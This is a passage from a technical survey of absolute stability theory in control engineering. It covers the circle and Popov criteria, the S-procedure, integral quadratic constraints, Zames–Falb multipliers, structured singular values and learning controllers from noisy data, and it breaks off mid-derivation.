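The system is a mass with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, attached to a linear spring and a nonlinear spring. The nonlinear spring's force is given by $\varphi$, which lies in the sector from 0 to $k$, and $c>0$ is the friction coefficient. Friction removes energy whenever the mass moves, so the mass comes to rest however large $k$ is.

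The circle criterion can't prove this for large $k$. The transfer function is $G(s)=-1/(s^2+cs+1)$, and the largest real part of $G(i\omega)$ is $1/(c(c+2))$, at $\omega^2=1+c$. A quadratic $V$ therefore exists only for $k<c(c+2)$, which is 0.21 when $c=0.1$.

We can see why by letting the second spring change with time. Take $c=0.1$ and $k=3$, and suppose the second spring pulls with slope 3 while the mass moves towards the centre and not at all while it moves away. The mass then speeds up under a stiff pull and slows down under a weaker one, so its amplitude grows by a factor of about 1.8 with each half swing. Since the amplitude grows even though the slope always stays in the sector, no quadratic $V$ can decrease for every spring in the sector. The circle criterion uses only the sector bound on the spring, which the fixed spring and the changing one both satisfy, so it can't prove stability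 for the fixed spring either.

E. S. Pyatnitsky showed in 1970 that, for components that vary with time, it is enough to consider linear components whose slope varies. Liberzon recounts that this let Pyatnitsky use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a tool of optimal control, to look for the most destabilising slope.

Checking only linear components with constant slopes is not enough to prove stability, even if the nonlinear component doesn't vary with time. In 1949 Mark Aizerman asked whether this check would be enough, which would have reduced Lur'e's problem to a routine test of linear systems. V. A. Pliss found a counterexample with three states in 1956. *The birth of the global stability theory* connects Aizerman's question to a Moscow seminar where he learned of earlier results on the stability of Watt's governor, the speed regulator of steam engines.

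Kalman conjectured in 1957 that stability for every constant slope would suffice if the derivative of $\varphi$ also stayed between the two limits. R. E. Fitts published counterexamples with four states in 1966. N. E. Barabanov later found mistakes in them, constructed other counterexamples, and proved the conjecture for systems with at most three states. Stability for every constant slope is therefore necessary but does not guarantee stability of the nonlinear loop in general. A common quadratic $V$ does guarantee it, but some stable loops have no such $V$.

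### Popov's criterion

The energy of the two springs is not a quadratic function of the state, because the energy stored in the second spring is the integral of $\varphi$. Lur'e and Postnikov had already proposed Lyapunov functions of this form:

$$V(x)=x^\top Px+2\lambda\int_0^{Cx}\varphi(s)\,ds,\qquad\lambda\ge0.$$

If $\varphi$ lies in the sector from 0 to $k$, it has the same sign as its argument, so the integral is never negative. The function $V$ depends on $\varphi$, which is unknown, so Boyd and colleagues describe $P$ and $\lambda$ as a recipe for building a Lyapunov function once $\varphi$ is given.

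The S-procedure still applies, because the rate of change of the integral is $\varphi(v)\dot v=w\,C(Ax+Bw)$, which is quadratic in $(x,w)$. The unknown function has disappeared again. With $g=w^2-kwCx$, the condition for $V$ to decrease is

$$\begin{bmatrix}-A^\top P-PA&-PB-\lambda A^\top C^\top-\tfrac12ykC^\top\\[2pt]-B^\top P-\lambda CA-\tfrac12ykC&y-2\lambda CB\end{bmatrix}\succ0,$$

an LMI in $P$, $\lambda$ and $y$. With a single nonlinearity, Boyd and colleagues note, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient for the decrease of a function of this form. With several, it is only sufficient.

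For the two springs, take

$$V=x_1^2+x_2^2+cx_1x_2+\tfrac12c^2x_1^2+2\int_0^{x_1}\varphi(s)\,ds.$$

Apart from the terms with $c$, this is twice the energy. Differentiating gives $f=c(x_1^2+x_2^2)+cx_1w$, and the multiplier $y=c/k$ completes the proof:

$$f+\frac ck\,(w^2-kx_1w)=c(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\frac ckw^2.$$

The right side is positive for every $k>0$, so the limit $c(c+2)$ is gone.

The integral helps because it lets $V$ depend on the component. For a linear component $w=hv$, the integral is $\tfrac12hv^2$ and $V$ becomes $x^\top(P+\lambda hC^\top C)x$, a different quadratic function for each slope $h$, whereas the circle criterion needs a single quadratic function that works for every slope. If the slope changed with time, the derivative of $V$ would gain an extra term and the proof would fail, which is correct because the conclusion can be false in that case.

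Vasile Popov arrived at the corresponding frequency condition in 1959–61. The loop is absolutely stable if $A$ is stable and some $q\ge0$ satisfies

$$\frac1k-\operatorname{Re}\big[(1+iq\omega)\,G(i\omega)\big]>0\quad\text{for every real }\omega.$$

With $q=0$ this is the circle criterion for the same sector. In terms of the LMI, $q=2\lambda/(yk)$. To check the condition graphically, engineers plot $\omega\operatorname{Im}G(i\omega)$ against $\operatorname{Re}G(i\omega)$ and look for a line of slope $1/q$ through the point $1/k$ on the real axis, with the whole curve on its left. Kalman and Yakubovich then connected this graphical test to the existence of $P$, which led to their lemma.

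Sine waves also show what Popov added to the circle criterion. If $v$ and $w$ are sine waves with a phase difference, the point $(v,w)$ traces an ellipse. A fixed function $\varphi$ can't produce an ellipse, since it gives only one $w$ for each $v$, but the circle criterion still has to allow for such pairs. Popov's extra term is proportional to the average of $w\dot v$, which is zero for any fixed function but not for an ellipse.

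Popov's test covered so many cases that many specialists expected it to be close to necessary. Liberzon quotes Aizerman saying that everyone in the field was sure of this. Yakubovich refuted this expectation in 1967 with an absolutely stable system that fails the test. Because the circle criterion is the case $q=0$, that system also has no quadratic Lyapunov function for its sector. In July 2026, *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (2026) reported a similar result for a stronger test, which applies when $\varphi$ never decreases. Its examples are discrete-time systems, and they disprove a conjecture of J. Carrasco.

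Other kinds of Lyapunov function can help in special cases. Proskurnikov and colleagues prove a version of the S-procedure for squares of other norms, such as the largest weighted coordinate of $x$. For this norm, the search for multipliers is a linear program, which is easier to solve than a semidefinite program, though a gap is possible. One application is a new proof that Aizerman's conjecture holds for positive systems, whose states stay nonnegative if they start nonnegative.

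### The name, the theorem and the computer

Lur'e and Postnikov used the S-procedure in 1944 without giving it a name or a general theory. Aizerman and Felix Gantmacher called it the "S-method" in a book on absolute stability, published in Russian in 1963. Boyd and colleagues date the book to 1964, the year of its English translation.

Pólik and Terlaky say the S in "S-procedure" stands for stability, after an auxiliary matrix $S$ used in constructing a Lyapunov function. Boyd and colleagues and Proskurnikov and colleagues trace the name to the same book but don't say what the S means. Pólik and Terlaky's explanation is plausible, but it rests on one survey written more than forty years after the book.

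Accounts also differ on where the method begins. Derinkuyu and Pınar credit Yakubovich in 1971 with the first definition of the S-procedure and the first proof of the S-lemma, while Boyd and colleagues start with Lur'e and Postnikov. The two accounts are compatible if the first dates the theory and the second dates the method's use. Engineers relied on the easy direction of the S-lemma for 27 years before Yakubovich proved the other direction. Later in the 1970s, Alexander Fradkov and Yakubovich treated the result as a theorem of Lagrangian duality for certain nonconvex quadratic problems. That made it a theorem of optimisation as well as control, although the two communities had little contact for decades.

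The calculations changed more slowly. In his 1951 book, Lur'e reduced the matrix conditions to polynomial inequalities and solved them by hand, which was feasible for systems with two or three states. Boyd and colleagues remark that early authors sometimes noticed the shape of the solution region, a parallelogram in some cases, but not that it was convex. Noticing this would not have helped them much, since nobody yet knew that convex problems were easy to solve. The graphical tests of the 1960s handled larger systems but did not extend well to more than one nonlinearity.

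In 1971 Jan Willems wrote that "the basic importance of the LMI seems to be largely unappreciated" and suggested using it in algorithms. E. S. Pyatnitsky and V. I. Skorodinsky did so in 1982, when they wrote Lur'e's problem with several nonlinearities as a convex optimisation problem and solved it with the ellipsoid algorithm, which encloses the solution in ever smaller ellipsoids. This algorithm was reliable but slow. The interior-point methods of Nesterov and Nemirovskii solved such problems quickly, and by 1993 Pascal Gahinet and Nemirovskii had written LMI-Lab, a program into which engineers could type matrix inequalities almost as they appear on paper. A year later, Boyd and colleagues considered a control problem solved once they had reduced it to LMIs.

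## Several uncertain components and dynamic multipliers

Most control loops contain more than one part that the engineer can't describe exactly. An aircraft may have several actuators that saturate, a delay in its sensors and a mass that changes as it burns fuel. Each of these adds its own quadratic constraint to the stability proof, and with several constraints the S-procedure can fail to prove a true claim.

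Keeping the constraints separate is still worthwhile. Take two components with inputs $v_1,v_2$ and outputs $w_1,w_2$, and suppose we know only that neither amplifies its input: $w_1^2\le v_1^2$ and $w_2^2\le v_2^2$. The linear part of the loop sets $v_1=10w_2$ and $v_2=\tfrac1{20}w_1$. A signal that goes once around the loop shrinks at least by half, so the loop should be stable. If we treat the pair as one component with $w_1^2+w_2^2\le v_1^2+v_2^2$, we can't prove this, because $w_1=0$, $w_2=1$ satisfies that inequality. Separate multipliers of 1 and 200 succeed:

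$$(w_1^2-v_1^2)+200\,(w_2^2-v_2^2)=\tfrac12w_1^2+100w_2^2 .$$

The right side is positive unless both outputs are zero, so no other signal can keep circulating.

### Constraints on whole signals

These inequalities hold at every instant, which is too much to ask of a component with memory. The output of a delay at time $t$ has nothing to do with its input at time $t$. Such a component may still obey a constraint on its signals as a whole. Say that a signal has finite energy if $\|v\|^2=\int_0^\infty|v(t)|^2dt$ is finite, and let $\hat v(i\omega)$ be its Fourier transform, which gives the size and phase of each frequency in it. A component $w=\Delta(v)$ satisfies the *integral quadratic constraint* (IQC) defined by $\Pi$ if

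$$\int_{-\infty}^\infty\begin{bmatrix}\hat v(i\omega)\\\hat w(i\omega)\end{bmatrix}^*\Pi(i\omega)\begin{bmatrix}\hat v(i\omega)\\\hat w(i\omega)\end{bmatrix}d\omega\ \le\ 0\quad\text{for every }v\text{ of finite energy.}$$

Here $\Pi(i\omega)$ is a Hermitian matrix (equal to its own conjugate transpose) that may change with frequency. If $\Pi$ is constant, the integral equals the time integral of the same quadratic form up to a factor of $2\pi$, so the sector condition is a special case. Megretski and Rantzer use the opposite sign for $\Pi$ in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1995; journal version 1997). They credit Yakubovich with introducing the term "integral quadratic constraint" in the 1970s, for systems with amplitude and frequency modulation.

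A delay shows why weights that depend on frequency are useful. Let $w(t)=v(t-\theta)-v(t)$ be the error that an unknown delay $\theta\le\theta_0$ causes. At frequency $\omega$ it satisfies

$$|\hat w|^2\le4\sin^2(\omega\theta_0/2)\,|\hat v|^2\quad\text{if }|\omega|\,\theta_0<\pi,$$

and $|\hat w|^2\le4|\hat v|^2$ at higher frequencies. The error is tiny for slow signals, however large it may be for fast ones. With a constant weight we could use only the factor 4, which doesn't depend on $\theta_0$ at all.

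### The stability theorem

Megretski and Rantzer collect all the uncertain components in one block $\Delta$ and connect it to a stable linear system with transfer matrix $G$:

$$v=Gw+d_1,\qquad w=\Delta(v)+d_2 .$$

The signals $d_1$ and $d_2$ are disturbances. The loop counts as stable if, up to any time $T$, the energy of $v$ and $w$ is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of the disturbances. The block $\Delta$ must be causal, so that its output never depends on future inputs, and its gain $\|\Delta\|$, the largest ratio of $\|\Delta(v)\|$ to $\|v\|$, must be finite. The loop is then stable under three conditions:

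1. For every $\tau$ from 0 to 1, the loop with $\tau\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$ is *well-posed*: its equations have a unique solution, which depends causally on the disturbances.
2. For every $\tau$ from 0 to 1, $\tau\Delta$ satisfies the IQC defined by $\Pi$.
3. For some $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\begin{bmatrix}G(i\omega)\\I\end{bmatrix}^*\Pi(i\omega)\begin{bmatrix}G(i\omega)\\I\end{bmatrix}\succeq\varepsilon I\quad\text{for every real }\omega.$$

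Papers that put a minus sign in the feedback, such as *Phase Robustness Analysis for Structured Perturbations in MIMO LTI Systems* (2024), impose the first two conditions on $-\tau\Delta$ instead.

The proof depends on the factor $\tau$. Conditions 2 and 3 give a constant $c$, the same for all $\tau$, with $\|v\|\le c\,\|v-\tau G\Delta(v)\|$ for every $v$ of finite energy. In an unstable loop $v$ could have infinite energy, and the IQC would not apply to it. So the proof starts at $\tau=0$, where there is no feedback and the loop is stable. If the loop is stable for one value of $\tau$, it stays stable when $\tau$ grows by any amount below $1/(c\,\|G\|\,\|\Delta\|)$. This bound doesn't depend on $\tau$, so finitely many steps reach $\tau=1$.

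Popov's criterion uses a constraint that holds only over infinite time. For a fixed function $w=\varphi(v)$ and a signal that starts at zero, $\int_0^Tw\dot v\,dt$ equals $\int_0^{v(T)}\varphi(s)\,ds$, which is usually positive and goes to zero only as the signal dies out. Megretski and Rantzer call such constraints *soft* and those that hold up to every time $T$ *hard*. Seiler, Packard and Balas note in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* that the theorem is unusual because its conclusion covers every finite time, even though its constraints may hold only over infinite time.

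The S-procedure enters when $\Delta$ satisfies several IQCs, with matrices $\Pi_1,\dots,\Pi_m$. Without disturbances $v=Gw$, so each constraint is a quadratic inequality in the signal $w$ alone:

$$g_i(w)=\int_{-\infty}^\infty\begin{bmatrix}G\hat w\\\hat w\end{bmatrix}^*\Pi_i\begin{bmatrix}G\hat w\\\hat w\end{bmatrix}d\omega\ \le\ 0 .$$

The claim is that only $w=0$ satisfies all of them, meaning that $f(w)=-\int|\hat w|^2d\omega\ge0$. The certificate $f+\sum y_ig_i\ge0$ is then condition 3 for $\Pi=\sum y_i\Pi_i$, with the multipliers scaled so that $\varepsilon=1$.

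If the entries of the $\Pi_i$ are rational functions of frequency, the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma turns condition 3 into an LMI in $P$ and the $y_i$, with the sum $\sum_iy_iM_i$ in place of the lemma's single matrix $M$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ now describe the linear system together with the filters that produce the frequency weights. Unlike in the circle criterion, $P$ need not be positive definite. With soft constraints, the Lyapunov function defined by $P$ can be negative and can temporarily increase, even though the loop is stable.

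### Norm-bounded components

The simplest IQC describes a component whose gain is at most 1. Its matrix is

$$\Pi=\begin{bmatrix}-I&0\\0&I\end{bmatrix},$$

which means $\|w\|^2\le\|v\|^2$. For single signals, condition 3 becomes $|G(i\omega)|^2\le1-\varepsilon$ at every frequency. This is the *small gain theorem*: a loop in which every signal shrinks is stable.

A component that is also linear and time-invariant can't move energy from one frequency to another, so $|\hat w|\le|\hat v|$ holds at each frequency. We can then multiply $\Pi$ by any bounded function $x(\omega)\ge0$. This factor doesn't affect whether condition 3 holds when there is only one component, but with several, each gets its own function, so the ratio of their multipliers can vary with frequency.

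In general, the more the engineer knows about a component, the more multipliers are available. Megretski and Rantzer list the choices for an unknown real gain, $w=\delta v$ with $|\delta|\le1$, where $v$ may be a vector. The matrix always has the form

$$\Pi=\begin{bmatrix}-X&Y\\Y^*&X\end{bmatrix},\qquad X\succeq0,\quad Y^*=-Y .$$

The terms with $Y$ cancel because $\delta$ is real, which leaves $-(1-\delta^2)\,\hat v^*X\hat v\le0$ when $\delta$ is constant.

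| What is known about $\delta$ | Permitted $X$ and $Y$ |
|---|---|
| may vary with time in any way | constant real matrices |
| periodic with period $T$ | functions of frequency that repeat every $2\pi/T$ |
| constant | any bounded functions of frequency |

For a gain that varies slowly, with $|\dot\delta|\le d$, there are multipliers between those for a constant gain and those for a gain that varies arbitrarily fast. They contain an error term that vanishes as $d$ goes to zero.

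### The Zames–Falb multiplier

A function with restricted slopes satisfies a richer family of constraints, which George Zames and Peter Falb published in 1968. Suppose first that $\varphi$ never decreases and that $\varphi(0)=0$. Its integral $\Phi$ is then convex, so the graph of $\Phi$ lies above each of its tangents. Comparing the values at $v(t)$ and at $v(t-s)$ gives

$$w(t)\,\big(v(t)-v(t-s)\big)\ \ge\ \Phi(v(t))-\Phi(v(t-s)).$$

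Integrated over all time, the right side is zero, because the two terms have the same integral. Hence

$$\int w(t)\,v(t)\,dt\ \ge\ \int w(t)\,v(t-s)\,dt\quad\text{for every shift }s.$$

The output therefore correlates at least as well with the present input as with any shifted copy of it. If $\varphi$ is also odd, meaning that $\varphi(-v)=-\varphi(v)$, the same holds for the shifted copy with its sign reversed. We can then add up many shifts with weights $h(s)$, and the result stays nonnegative as long as the weights are small enough in total:

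$$\int w(t)\Big(v(t)+\int h(s)\,v(t-s)\,ds\Big)dt\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{if}\quad\int|h(s)|\,ds\le1 .$$

If $\varphi$ is not odd, $h$ must not take positive values.

When the slopes of $\varphi$ lie between 0 and $k$, the input $v$ can be replaced by $v-w/k$, since the pairs $(v-w/k,\,w)$ still lie on a curve that never falls. If $H$ is the Fourier transform of $h$ (reversed in time, which doesn't affect the condition on $h$), the matrix of the IQC is

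$$\Pi=\begin{bmatrix}0&-(1+H)\\-(1+H)^*&\tfrac2k(1+\operatorname{Re}H)\end{bmatrix}.$$

This is the multiplier behind the O'Shea–Zames–Falb test, whose limits the July 2026 counterexamples established.

Megretski and Rantzer show its strength on a saturating actuator in a loop with $G=-\kappa P$, where $\kappa$ is the controller's gain and

$$P(s)=\frac{s^2}{s^3+2s^2+2s+1}.$$

The circle criterion proves stability for $\kappa<8.12$ and Popov's criterion for $\kappa<8.90$. The Zames–Falb multiplier with $H=-1/(1+i\omega)$ proves it for every $\kappa>0$, provided we scale $H$ down very slightly to make the inequality strict. The denominator of $P$ factors as $(s+1)(s^2+s+1)$, and this $H$ makes $1+H=i\omega/(1+i\omega)$. What remains is

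$$\operatorname{Re}\big[(1+H)^*P(i\omega)\big]=|1+H|^2\,\frac{\omega^2}{(1-\omega^2)^2+\omega^2}\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Adding an unknown delay gives the loop two uncertain components. The small gain theorem proves stability only for $\kappa<1.37$, whatever the bound on the delay. Combining the Zames–Falb constraint for the actuator with the frequency-weighted constraints for the delay gives a limit on $\kappa$ that depends on the bound on the delay.

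We can also get new IQCs from stability proofs that don't use quadratic functions. Suppose someone has shown, by any method, that the loop formed by a component $\Delta$ and a particular system $G_0$ amplifies disturbances by a limited amount, so that $\|v\|^2\le d\,\|v-G_0\Delta(v)\|^2$ for every $v$. This inequality is an IQC for $\Delta$, and we can use it in any other loop that contains $\Delta$. Megretski and Rantzer apply the idea to a gain that varies quickly between $-1$ and 1, for which nonquadratic Lyapunov functions give stronger stability results than the circle criterion.

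### Why the S-procedure is exact for signals

With several IQCs one would expect the same losses as in finite dimensions. Alexandre Megretski and Sergei Treil proved in a paper of 1993 that there are none. Let $f,g_1,\dots,g_m$ be quadratic forms on signals of finite energy, and suppose that delaying a signal doesn't change their values. Suppose also that some signal satisfies every constraint strictly. Then $f(z)\ge0$ for all signals $z$ with $g_1(z)\le0,\dots,g_m(z)\le0$ if and only if there are $y_i\ge0$ with

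$$f(z)+\sum_{i=1}^my_i\,g_i(z)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every signal }z .$$

The number of constraints can be any finite $m$.

The proof is shorter than that of Dines's theorem. Take two signals $p$ and $q$ and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Play $\sqrt\lambda\,p$ first and start $\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,q$ after a delay of $s$:

$$z_s(t)=\sqrt\lambda\,p(t)+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,q(t-s).$$

Each form takes the value $\lambda g_i(p)+(1-\lambda)g_i(q)$ at $z_s$, plus a cross term in both signals. As $s$ grows, the two signals overlap less and the cross term goes to zero. So the values at a single signal can come as close as we like to any point on the segment between the values at $p$ and those at $q$. The closure of the set of values is therefore convex, which is all the separation argument needs. Fradkov, in *Conic S-Procedure And Constrained Dissipativity*, describes Yakubovich's generalisation,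 in which any sequence of operators can replace the delays if, in the limit, it preserves the values of the forms and makes the cross terms vanish.

In terms of averages, a random counterexample now always yields an ordinary one, because a signal has room to run through the random outcomes one after another. This doesn't make the S-procedure any stronger. In the three-sign example, replace each sign by a signal of energy 1. The S-procedure still proves that

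$$\int(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)\,dt\ \ge\ -\tfrac32,$$

and now the bound is exact, since three sine waves 120 degrees apart, each lasting one period, attain it. The true minimum has dropped from $-1$ to $-\tfrac32$ to meet the bound.

In the stability problem, no signal satisfies the constraints strictly, since the claim to be proved is that only $w=0$ satisfies them. We can instead use the set of values of $(g_1,\dots,g_m)$ for signals of energy 1, because the closure of this set is also convex. If the closure contains no point with all coordinates at most zero, a plane separates it from those points and gives the multipliers. Otherwise, there are signals of energy 1 that violate the constraints by as little as we like. Megretski and Rantzer add that in this case some bounded operator satisfies all the IQCs and makes the loop unstable. This operator may not resemble the real component, which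 could have properties that none of the IQCs express. When the search for multipliers fails, the remedy is to describe the component better, as the step from Popov's multipliers to those of Zames and Falb did.

*Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) proves a related result for a single multiplier $\Pi$. Suppose $\Pi$ has a suitable factorisation and two stable systems are connected in a loop. The loop is stable for every choice of the first system in the class that $\Pi$ defines if and only if the second system satisfies the complementary frequency inequality.

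### The structured singular value

The contrast with time-invariant components is sharp. Suppose each of $m$ components is linear and time-invariant with gain at most 1. At a given frequency, component $k$ then acts as multiplication by a complex number $\delta_k$ with $|\delta_k|\le1$, and $G$ is a complex matrix $M$. John Doyle defined the *structured singular value* as

$$\mu(M)=\frac1{\min\{\|\Delta\|:\ \Delta\text{ diagonal},\ I-M\Delta\text{ not invertible}\}},$$

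where $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest $|\delta_k|$. The loop is stable for all such components exactly when $\mu(G(i\omega))<1$ at every frequency, infinity included.

Computing $\mu$ is hard, so engineers use an upper bound, which is the S-procedure again. Some $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|\le1$ makes $I-M\Delta$ singular exactly when a nonzero complex vector $w$ satisfies $|w_k|^2\le|(Mw)_k|^2$ for every $k$. To rule this out, we look for multipliers $y_k>0$ such that

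$$\sum_ky_k\big(|w_k|^2-|(Mw)_k|^2\big)>0\quad\text{for every }w\ne0 .$$

If $D$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $\sqrt{y_k}$, this means $\|DMD^{-1}\|<1$. The smallest value of $\|DMD^{-1}\|$ over all $D$ is the *scaling bound* on $\mu(M)$. For the opening example, the bound is $\sqrt{10/20}\approx0.71$, while $\|M\|=10$.

At a single frequency, signals cannot be spread over time, so the losses seen in finite dimensions return. Packard and Doyle's *The Complex Structured Singular Value* tabulates the cases where the bound always equals $\mu$. For *full blocks*, which are complex components that can be any matrix within their norm bound, the bound always equals $\mu$ with up to three blocks, but not always with four. This agrees with the earlier result for complex variables, which allowed three quadratic forms: one for the claim and two for the constraints. Here the claim is that $w=0$,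 which adds no quadratic form, so all three forms can be constraints.

A parameter that appears in several places uses up more of this allowance. With $m_r$ repeated real parameters, $m_c$ repeated complex ones and $m_C$ full blocks, the multipliers with $X$ and $Y$ from the table above always give the exact value if and only if

$$2(m_r+m_c)+m_C\le3 .$$

Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu, in *A Dual Formulation of Mixed μ and on the Losslessness of (D,G) Scaling*, prove this rule and derive from it a variant of the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma. In cases the rule doesn't cover, the gap between $\mu$ and its upper bound can be large. Megretski (1993), in *On the gap between structured singular values and their upper bounds*, shows that the ratio of the bound to $\mu$ grows at most linearly with the number of blocks. Treil, in *The Gap Between Complex Structured Singular Value µ and Its Upper Bound*,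 proves that no constant bounds this ratio for matrices of all sizes.

Now let the components vary with time in any way, as long as each is linear and causal with gain at most 1. The constraints become $\|w_k\|^2\le\|v_k\|^2$ for whole signals, with one constant multiplier each, and the shifting argument applies. Jeff Shamma showed, as did Megretski and Treil, that the resulting test is exact for any number of components: the loop is stable for all of them, with a uniform bound on its response, if and only if a single constant $D$ gives $\|DG(i\omega)D^{-1}\|\le1-\varepsilon$ at every frequency, for some $\varepsilon>0$. This test is easier than the one for time-invariant components, even though it covers a larger class. It also guarantees stability for time-invariant components, but it is stricter than necessary for them because $D$ cannot change with frequency. *When Is (D,G)-Scaling Both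 Necessary and Sufficient*, by Meinsma, Iwasaki and Fu, identifies a class of time-varying components for which the test with $X$ and $Y$ is also exact.

### Matrices as multipliers

So far each constraint's multiplier has been a number or a function of frequency. In 2000 Tetsuya Iwasaki and colleagues proved a theorem in which the multiplier is a matrix chosen from a set. Let $\mathcal S$ be a convex set of symmetric matrices that contains every positive multiple of each member. It is *lossless* if every nonzero $H\succeq0$ with $\langle S,H\rangle\le0$ for all $S\in\mathcal S$ is a sum of terms $pp^\top$, as many as its rank, each with $p^\top Sp\le0$ for all $S\in\mathcal S$. Sturm and Zhang's lemma proves that such a decomposition exists for one constraint. The theorem states that if $\mathcal S$ is lossless, then $x^\top Fx>0$ holds for every $x\neq0$ that satisfies all the constraints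 $x^\top Sx\le0$ if and only if $F+S\succ0$ for some $S\in\mathcal S$. *Optimal Guaranteed Cost Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems subject to Structured Uncertainties* (2018) uses this theorem to design controllers.

One use is a frequency condition that matters only for slow signals, say $|\omega|\le\varpi$. Fradkov shows that, for a controllable system $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ and a symmetric $M$, the inequality

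$$\begin{bmatrix}(i\omega I-A)^{-1}B\\I\end{bmatrix}^*M\begin{bmatrix}(i\omega I-A)^{-1}B\\I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0$$

holds at all these frequencies (leaving out any where the inverse doesn't exist) exactly when the integral over time of the quadratic form with matrix $M$ in $(x,u)$ is nonnegative for all motions from rest that have finite energy and satisfy

$$\int_0^\infty\dot x\dot x^\top dt\ \preceq\ \varpi^2\int_0^\infty xx^\top dt .$$

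The constraint is a matrix inequality, so its multiplier is a positive semidefinite matrix $Q$. The shifting argument again guarantees that nothing is lost.

The two September 2026 papers mentioned earlier add exact cases that don't involve signals. In *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure*, where the constraints are weighted sums of squares, the claim may contain linear terms if its constant is positive. This restriction is mild because $x=0$ satisfies such constraints, so a negative constant would make the claim false. *Sharp Quadratic Majorants of Weighted Power Means of Quadratic Forms* treats non-quadratic claims, such as $\sqrt{q_1(x)\,q_2(x)}\le q_0(x)$ for nonnegative forms $q_1$ and $q_2$. This claim is true if there is a single number $t>0$ such that $\tfrac12(tq_1+q_2/t)\le q_0$ everywhere. The paper's theorem extends Yuan's lemma from the smaller of two forms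 to weighted power means, with multipliers that depend on the kind of mean.

### The full-block S-procedure

Many systems depend on parameters that the controller can't choose, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude. If the dependence is rational, we can move the parameters into a matrix $\Delta$ and write

$$w=\Delta v,\qquad v=Cx+Dw,$$

where $\Delta$ may be any member of a closed and bounded set $\mathbf\Delta$. For parameters $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$, $\Delta$ is usually diagonal with the parameters as its entries, some of them repeated. The claim is that a quadratic form $f(x,w)$ is positive at every nonzero pair $(x,w)$ that satisfies these equations for some $\Delta\in\mathbf\Delta$.

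Carsten Scherer's *full-block S-procedure*, which dates from 1997, makes this claim equivalent to the existence of a symmetric matrix $\Pi$ with two properties:

$$\begin{bmatrix}I\\\Delta\end{bmatrix}^\top\Pi\begin{bmatrix}I\\\Delta\end{bmatrix}\preceq0\quad\text{for every }\Delta\in\mathbf\Delta,$$

$$f(x,w)+\begin{bmatrix}v\\w\end{bmatrix}^\top\Pi\begin{bmatrix}v\\w\end{bmatrix}>0\quad\text{for every }(x,w)\neq0,\ \text{with }v=Cx+Dw .$$

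The two conditions prove the claim in the usual way. For the converse, we define the quadratic form of $\Pi$ at $(v,w)$ as minus the smallest value of $f(x,w)-\varepsilon(\|x\|^2+\|w\|^2)$ over all $x$ with $Cx+Dw=v$. If some pairs $(v,w)$ have no such $x$, we add a large negative term for those pairs. The second condition then holds by construction, and the first follows from the claim if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Megretski and Rantzer use the same construction for stability with a quadratic Lyapunov function.

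The theorem is exact for any number of parameters because $\Pi$ may be a full matrix, even when $\Delta$ is diagonal. The first condition is now the difficult one to check, because it is a separate matrix inequality for each $\Delta$. If $\mathbf\Delta$ is a polytope and the lower right block of $\Pi$ is positive semidefinite, checking the corners is enough, but $m$ independent parameters with upper and lower limits have $2^m$ corners, so ten parameters require 1,024 matrix inequalities. Engineers can avoid these inequalities by restricting $\Pi$ to the form with $X$ and $Y$, which satisfies the first condition automatically, but the test may then no longer be exact.

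The theorem also reduces computation when the number of parameters is moderate. For example, suppose $\dot x=(A+B\Delta(t)C)x$ has 50 states and five parameters that vary arbitrarily between limits. Checking Lyapunov's inequality at all 32 corners requires 32 matrix inequalities of size 50, or 1,600 rows in total. A full-block multiplier requires one inequality of size 55 and 32 of size 5, or 215 rows, but adds 55 unknowns. Megretski and Rantzer prove that exactly the same matrices $P$ satisfy both tests, provided that $A$ is stable and $\Delta=0$ is one of the permitted values.

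### Controllers from noisy data

Sometimes the engineer has no equations at all, only measurements. Suppose that a system follows

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t)+e(t)$$

with unknown $A$ and $B$ and unknown noise $e$. Put the measured states, inputs and next states side by side as the columns of matrices $X$, $U$ and $X_+$, and let $S$ be $X$ stacked on top of $U$. The noise matrix is then $E=X_+-[A\ B]S$. If we know a bound $EE^\top\preceq\Phi$, the systems that could have produced the data are those for which $Z=[A\ B]^\top$ satisfies

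$$\begin{bmatrix}I\\Z\end{bmatrix}^\top N\begin{bmatrix}I\\Z\end{bmatrix}\preceq0,\qquad N=\begin{bmatrix}X_+X_+^\top-\Phi&-X_+S^\top\\-SX_+^\top&SS^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

The aim is to find one controller $u=Kx$ and one quadratic Lyapunov function that work for all these systems. This requires a $P\succ0$ with $P-(A+BK)P(A+BK)^\top\succ0$ for every possible $(A,B)$, which is also a quadratic matrix inequality in $Z$:

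$$\begin{bmatrix}I\\Z\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}I\\Z\end{bmatrix}\succ0,\qquad M=\begin{bmatrix}P&0\\0&-\begin{bmatrix}I\\K\end{bmatrix}P\begin{bmatrix}I\\K\end{bmatrix}^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, prove a *matrix S-lemma* for such implications. Suppose that some $Z$ satisfies the constraint strictly and that $SS^\top$ is positive definite, which means that the experiments varied the states and inputs enough. Then the claim holds for every $Z$ permitted by the data if and only if

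$$M+yN\succ0\quad\text{for some number }y\ge0 .$$

Under these assumptions, one multiplier is enough, even though both the constraint and the claim are matrix inequalities. If the quadratic form of $N$ is at most zero at a nonzero vector $(\xi,\eta)$, completing the square shows that some permitted $Z$ satisfies $Z\xi=\eta$, so the claim implies that the form of $M$ is positive there. This is an implication between two ordinary quadratic forms, so the theorem for two nonstrict inequalities gives the multiplier $y$. Noise-free data need the separate lemma described with the S-lemma.

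The unknown $K$ multiplies $P$ in $M$, but the substitution $L=KP$ removes the product. With $N_{ij}$ for the blocks of $N$, the condition becomes

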